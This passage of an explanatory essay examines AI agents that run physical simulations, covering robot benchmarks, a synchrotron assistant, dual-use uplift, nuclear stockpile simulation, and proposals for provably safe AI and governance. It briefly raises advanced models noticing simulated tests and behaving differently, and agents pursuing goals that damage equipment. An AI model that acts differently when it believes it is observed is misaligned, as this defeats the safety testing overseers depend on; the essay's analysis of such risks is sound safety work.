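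The results on real robots are encouraging but limited. NVIDIA reports about 80 per cent success in 20 real navigation trials for another system trained in simulation. With so few trials, the true rate could be below 60 or above 90 per cent. The Decoder describes a project by NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University that recorded how a real humanoid robot's movements differed from the simulated ones, then trained a second model to correct for the difference. This cut the error by about 53 per cent compared with existing methods. The project still needed physical trials to collect the data, and these damaged two robots.

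Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which language models directly controlled a humanoid. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released the test in November 2026. Nine models wrote and ran code to steer a simulated robot with 29 joints, while a separate controller kept it upright. The models had five practice runs for each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The scored attempts took place in rooms they hadn't seen.

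GPT-6.2 Astra came first and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for walking through a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If full marks mean ten successes out of ten, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

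The whole test took place in simulation. It shows that practice in a simulator can carry over to a new room in the same simulator, but a real hand and a real plate might behave differently.

### An experiment without a simulator

Agents can already run complicated equipment without simulating it first. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at the Advanced Light Source, a *synchrotron* in Berkeley, California. A synchrotron is a ring in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and emit X-rays and other light, here for dozens of experiments at once. The facility's control system has more than 230,000 variables. If a mistake interrupts the beam, all the experiments usually stop for at least half an hour.

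The ring contains devices with rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle and give off light. Operators can widen or narrow the gap between the rows. A user asked the assistant to look up the largest and smallest gaps of the last three days, move each device from one to the other and back, and measure the height of the beam at 30 points along the way. The user wanted to know whether the height depended on whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

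The assistant wrote out a complete plan before it used any tools. It found the right variables, retrieved the old data, wrote the programs, ran the scan and plotted the results, which showed no significant difference between the two directions. Hellert and colleagues say that the preparation would typically take an expert several hours by hand and took a few minutes with the assistant, which made it about a hundred times faster. The measurements still took about an hour, so if the preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would go from six hours to just over one.

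The assistant had the means to act, but it didn't predict how the beam would respond. It probably didn't need to, because the scan stayed within gaps the ring had used in the previous three days. The user also supplied the goal and most of the procedure, including how long to wait after each movement. The assistant needed an operator's approval to change any setting.

Others are now combining the two abilities. According to EIN Presswire's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators*, a press release from the Berkeley laboratory, a group of American national laboratories plans to extend the assistant to other accelerators and build detailed simulations of them. An assistant with such a simulation could suggest settings that no operator has tried. That would be more useful than repeating a familiar scan, but nobody would have tested the simulation at those settings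 either. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites similar agents for X-ray instruments, scanning microscopes and quantum sensors.

### Why this matters for safety

The argument for concern is that people often learn a machine is dangerous by seeing it fail, and an agent that practices in a simulator fails less often in front of them. If it needs 1,000 attempts to master a task and makes 990 of them in a simulator, most of its failures will happen there, and people can see at most ten real attempts.

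Having fewer accidents is good in itself, but simulated failures can also leave better records than real ones. If the agent's simulator is a program on a computer that its developers control, they can store every attempt and look at the plans the agent rejected. But somebody has to read those records or build a system that does, and the developers may not have access to simulations that the agent runs elsewhere.

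Simulation can also make longer plans possible. If each step of a 20-step plan independently has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 36 per cent chance. If rehearsing in the simulator raises the chance for each step to 99 per cent, the chance for the whole plan rises to 82 per cent. This only works if the simulator is still accurate at the end of the plan. Chaos and unmeasured inputs can prevent that unless the agent can stop and measure along the way.

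An agent with a good simulator can foresee side effects too. NVIDIA describes an application, built with GPT-6 Astra, that shows how a simulated gas turbine responds to changes in load or to a stuck fuel valve. An agent meant to protect the turbine could use the application to find settings to avoid. An agent whose only goal is maximum power could use it to get more power from the turbine while wearing it out. A better simulator would make either agent more effective, which improves safety only if the agent's goal includes avoiding damage.

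An agent with good goals can still cause harm after being told about a danger. In a separate experiment with the simulated humanoid, Artificial Analysis told nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once. The most likely explanation is clumsiness, since the models had trouble with grasping throughout the benchmark.

Because of the optimiser's curse, an agent that trusts its simulator too much will often choose plans that work less well than it expects. If the agent has the wrong goals, its failed plans might expose it early. But failed plans can also do damage, and an agent that overrates its plans may try things a more cautious agent would not.

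### People and equipment

There are two good objections to this argument. The first is that most plans with large consequences depend on people, and physics doesn't predict what people do. An agent could simulate a bridge perfectly and still fail to predict whether the city council will pay for it. Chu and colleagues put social systems in a separate category because predictions about them have to account for beliefs, goals and norms. Unlike physical objects, people also react to the plan itself. For example, a council may change its vote when it learns who proposed the bridge.

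This objection defeats the idea that an agent could work out how to reach a social goal from physics alone, but it leaves two possibilities open. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about people, so an agent might predict people reasonably well without simulating them and use physics only for the physical parts of its plan. Some plans also need very little cooperation once they have started. An agent that already controls a chemical plant may mainly need to know how the plant will behave in the next ten minutes, which a simulator could predict.

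The second objection is that access to equipment may limit agents more than the quality of their predictions does. The Berkeley assistant supports this, since it did useful work without a simulator but could do nothing to the machine without permission. Laurente-Ticong describes further support from an experiment with real robot arms, in which a version of OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and a typical attempt took 16.6 minutes. The researchers, from a group called Robocurve, then let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts and needed about four minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts are few, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3 per cent of the time. The model was the same in both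 cases, so better knowledge of physics doesn't explain any of the improvement.

For most agents today, the second objection is probably right. An agent with no robot, laboratory or control system gains little from predicting a physical process exactly. However, this limit is loosening. According to Docca, agents can use a programming interface to call the skills of GR00T 2, NVIDIA's new robot model, run them in sequence and recover from errors. As more equipment comes with such an interface, the quality of an agent's predictions will matter more. An agent without equipment can also give its plan to a person who has some, though the result then depends on that person's skill and intentions.

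## Harmful and protective uses, and how they are governed

An agent that can run simulations may supply the expertise that a person with a workshop or laboratory lacks. *Uplift* is how much more someone can do with a tool than without it. The ability to simulate is *dual-use* because the same uplift could help one person design a safer dam and another design a weapon.

### What a person gains

An agent could let someone run specialist software without years of training. It could also try far more designs than a person has time for, so people would have fewer to build and test.

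Suppose that one in 200 designs for a valve works, and that the only way to find out is to build each one. On average, it takes 200 prototypes to find a good design. Now suppose a simulator passes 90 per cent of the designs that work and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those that don't. Among the designs that it passes, the share that work is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 0.083$$

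or about one in 12. The designer now needs around 220 simulations but only 12 prototypes. With a worse simulator, one that passes 20 per cent of the bad designs, the number of prototypes rises to 45. If a silent error makes the simulator no better than chance, the designer is back to 200 and may not know why.

Even with the good simulator, somebody has to obtain the materials, build the 12 prototypes and test them. The designer also needs measurements to find out how often the simulator is wrong. For sensitive subjects, those measurements and the best simulation codes may be secret.

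*GPUPhysBench*, MooseBench and *FrontierPhysics* score what an agent produces by itself, so they don't measure uplift. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have an agent with similar people who have only textbooks, a search engine and ordinary software. The large time savings claimed, such as the hundredfold speed-up at the Berkeley synchrotron, are skilled researchers' estimates about their own work, so they are weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

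### Replacing nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, after more than a thousand nuclear tests. It kept the weapons and needed to know whether they would remain safe and reliable as they aged. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is now responsible for this work, the government set up its simulation programme in the mid-1990s in response to the end of testing (NNSA, 2022). Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalls in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that many weapons designers were "extremely skeptical" that computer models could replace the tests, and that he overruled them.

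The programme could draw on the results of the earlier tests. The budget document *Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign* describes "baseline" models that mostly interpolated within this data, meaning they estimated values between measured ones. It contrasts them with a predictive capability, which must give accurate results outside the range of the tests. Someone who has timed how fast 200 and 300 grams of coffee cool can make a good guess for 250 grams, but not for a bathtub. A ten-year NNSA strategy accepts interpolation with the older, well-calibrated codes but calls extrapolation with them "certainly perilous".

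Later codes had fewer adjustable numbers that only a nuclear test could settle, but physical experiments continued. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes a plan to base confidence in the weapons on validated simulation. The plan also kept plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories still says the programme's success depends on giving its users validated tools.

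This history suggests that simulation is a poor substitute for missing data. A newcomer with a capable agent would have no test results to calibrate against, even with an excellent knowledge of physics. This is only partly reassuring, because the American programme has to vouch for particular weapons with high confidence, while someone who wants to cause harm may accept a design that often fails. Some other dangerous technologies also have much more published data.

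### Easier access

The American government and its laboratories are making simulation easier to use, mostly for good reasons. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, simulation models, AI agents, scientific data and tools for automated experiments. The mission covers fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 (270 days) to try to demonstrate an initial working version for at least one scientific challenge. The Department of Energy (2025) says the mission will double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

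The combination matters more than any one part because an agent on such a platform could run a simulation, compare it with data that the public doesn't have, and propose an experiment to settle a doubt. The platform could therefore supply some of what simulation alone does not. The order requires outside collaborators to comply with classification and export-control rules and calls for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users, but it doesn't require anyone to test what the agents could help an approved user do.

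Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee leads nine of the mission's 300 projects and contributes to 32 more, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Researchers there connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates variations of existing code, to the Frontier supercomputer to make scientific programs faster and more energy-efficient. The tool helped experts who already had one of the world's most powerful computers, and Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, says some work that could have taken months or even years took days. But experts must still test and review the code before anyone uses it, and Hernandez says people are becoming the bottleneck in checking what AI produces.

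The company Rescale (2026) announced in June that the Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore laboratories were proposing to work with it so that engineers across American industry could run the laboratories' simulation codes through AI agents. The agents would set up the grid, select the hardware and tune the solver, and users would need "no specialized HPC expertise" (HPC is high-performance computing). Rescale says its agents already run some of Oak Ridge's manufacturing codes.

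This is a company's announcement about its own product, and it includes no error rates. An agent that can run a program on a supercomputer also can't necessarily tell whether the program's physics is right. Some MooseBench files, for example, ran with the wrong equations. A manufacturer that relied on such an agent without an expert could get wrong results faster than before.

The proposal also shows that restricting who may use simulation tools can have little effect. Anyone can already download AMReX, the Berkeley laboratory's framework for such simulations. Peter Nugent, who leads the project there, says that many manufacturers couldn't use the laboratories' tools because they lacked the expertise to configure and validate them. If agents can supply that expertise, they can supply it to anyone who downloads the code, including people Rescale would turn away as customers.

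### Simulation as protection

Reactor safety depends partly on simulation, and agents could help engineers examine more of the possible accidents. A plant with 50 components that can fail has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 possible sets of three. Engineers don't have time to set up simulations of all of these by hand, but an agent could at least find the ones that deserve an expert's attention.

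Better prediction has already made structures much safer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Simulation is one way engineers now apply that theory to a particular bridge.

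Disaster forecasting can also save lives, and tsunamis show why it needs more than a formula. In the open ocean, a tsunami travels at a speed of about

$$v = \sqrt{gh}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth of the water. At a depth of 4,000 metres this is around 200 metres per second, so the wave takes about ten hours to cross 7,000 kilometres. That makes the arrival time fairly easy to predict. How far the water will run inland depends on the shape of the sea floor and the coast, and predicting that requires a simulation. A small town may have nobody who can set one up. An agent could help to prepare it years before it is needed, which would also leave time for an expert to check it.

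Simulation can also help with slower dangers. Oak Ridge researchers are studying how much water the southeastern United States will have in the future, to help plan the region's electricity generation. They are also examining whether AI models can make some predictions faster than large conventional simulations, which would let them explore more scenarios.

People who use simulation for protection have some advantages over those who would use it for harm. A reactor operator can license the best simulation codes, take measurements in its own plant and pay for tests, which a malicious amateur usually can't. But protective simulations need to be much more reliable, because an undetected error in a flood map can leave people in a house they should have left, while one in a weapon design may spare the intended victims.

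Simulation can also expose dangerous behaviour in a machine before its release. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) gave language models more than 400 instructions to write code for flying drones. Some instructions were harmless, some were malicious, and some were unintentionally dangerous, such as flying above a car and then landing. The researchers ran the code in a flight simulator to check for collisions.

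GPT-3.5-turbo scored 13.7 per cent for avoiding collisions with an ordinary prompt and 95 per cent when the prompt included examples of safe behaviour. The examples helped less with the accidental dangers. All the models are from 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't describe current ones. A good score could also be misleading, because a drone avoids collisions if the code fails to get it off the ground. The small model CodeLlama scored 99 per cent for avoiding collisions but did poorly at writing code that worked.

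Simulated tests may become less informative as models improve. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of robots and other physical AI, think advanced models will probably notice when their surroundings are simulated and behave differently. Real-world tests are expensive, and staging some of the most dangerous situations would be unethical. The three also say that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm from an impact, such as a robot arm hitting a worker, which would exclude harm caused by a robot handing a knife to a toddler.

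The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that an agent that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because it can make errors when it observes its surroundings, evaluates its plans or carries them out.

### Proving limits on harm

Tests cover only the cases that somebody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which would use a mathematical argument to bound the harm an AI system can do. It has three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

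For the robot that serves coffee, the specification could be that nobody receives coffee hotter than 65 degrees. The world model could be the cooling equation in a 20-degree room, with a starting temperature T₀ anywhere between 88 and 92 degrees and a k anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06. The coffee is hottest when T₀ is as large and k as small as the model allows. It is therefore enough to check that one combination for a wait of t minutes:

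$$20 + 72\,e^{-0.04t} \le 65 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge 11.75$$

A robot that always waits 12 minutes meets the specification for every combination in the model, including all those that nobody has simulated.

But if somebody puts a lid on the cup, k falls to 0.02 and the coffee is still at about 77 degrees after 12 minutes. The customer may burn their mouth even though the proof contains no mistake. This is the main objection to the proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the real world.

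The forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the objection with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out some faults in the lander's software, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. According to the post, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

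Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, and their first reply is that the world model should include its own uncertainty. Widening the range for k to start at 0.02 extends the proof to the lid, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy. The robot becomes less useful, though, because it has to wait 23.5 minutes, and by then the coffee in a fast-cooling cup may be down to 37 degrees.

They also show how to lower confidence in a proof if the model might be wrong, since small chances of error add up over many steps here too. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would require an error chance of about one in 100,000 per step, and good evidence for that number.

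They also reply that many of the worst scenarios assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which they argue would mean that sufficiently accurate world models can be built. This isn't entirely convincing, because an agent can succeed with a rough model by measuring and correcting as it goes. It also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the agent might do. Their more convincing argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

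Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, argues for a more practical answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*: engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. The robot could serve its coffee in a cup that unlocks only when a built-in thermometer reads less than 65 degrees. The proof would then need assumptions about the thermometer and the lock, but none about k. This could work for a lot of equipment, but it works less well when the danger depends on the weather or the human body, which engineers can't redesign.

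A safety specification can also leave something out. For example, a robot that pours coffee at 60 degrees into somebody's lap has obeyed a rule that limits coffee to 65 degrees. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such omissions reflect a fundamental limit on specifying correct behaviour, not just a practical one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs that experts can read and audit, which they consider safer than a trained network whose workings nobody can inspect. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) treats the quality of such models as a safety concern and notes that existing ways of measuring it often assume a correct reference model exists. *World Models in Pieces* (2026)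 argues that guarantees covering every possible goal become uninformative because a few very hard goals weaken them. It proposes certifying only the parts of an agent's world model that the agent's behaviour shows to be accurate.

Progress on physical systems has been slow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on the idea since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. Its purpose was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

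In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in 2027. Its first focus is cybersecurity, where the world model can be much more exact because it mostly has to describe other software. Power grids and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. For scientific models, such as climate models, Ammann suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness.

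### Rules and options

Export controls already cover some simulation software. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries, lists software specially designed for modelling or simulating missiles, and its members apply the list through their own laws. American export rules generally don't apply to published software. Such rules work better for a finished program, which an exporter can hand over or withhold, than for a new one that an AI agent writes from published methods.

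AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, whose test was whether a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all listed specific dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. None of the three treated physical simulation as a separate capability to measure. A test of whether a model can help with weapons might involve simulation, but it could miss a general improvement in simulation that matters for many kinds of harm. The companies often revise these documents, so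 later versions may differ.

A controlled trial could measure that improvement. Half of the participants would get an agent, the other half would get only ordinary software and textbooks, and everyone would design something harmless, such as a valve. The researchers would have to build and test the designs, because a beginner's simulation can look right and be wrong. If 10 per cent of people succeed without the agent and 30 per cent succeed with it, a trial with about 60 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The results would help governments decide which restrictions are worth imposing.

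Restricting specialist codes makes most sense when their value comes from secret measurements. An agent can write a solver from the published literature, as *GPUPhysBench* shows, but it can't look up unpublished test results. Restricting general packages such as OpenFOAM would achieve much less because copies are already widely available. It would also deprive the engineers who check dams and bridges of a useful tool.

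Vetting users is more flexible, because the same laboratory can admit a reactor engineer and refuse a stranger. It works as long as people have to go through an institution to get the data, the codes or the best agents. It doesn't apply to someone who runs an open model at home. Qwen3.6-27B, which simulated the silicon detector, is small enough to run at home, although it had tools and a reference result that people had prepared. Vetting can therefore deny some people the most capable help, but it can't stop them from running simulations altogether.

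Monitoring large computations looks like the weakest of the four options. A cloud provider could easily notice a job as large as a detailed car simulation, but car makers run such jobs routinely, and the provider can't tell a job's purpose from its size. It would have to inspect its customers' designs, which many companies would refuse to allow. Smaller simulations that fit on a single GPU would escape notice. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment avoid this problem, because someone who has finished a design on a home computer still has to buy what is needed to build it.
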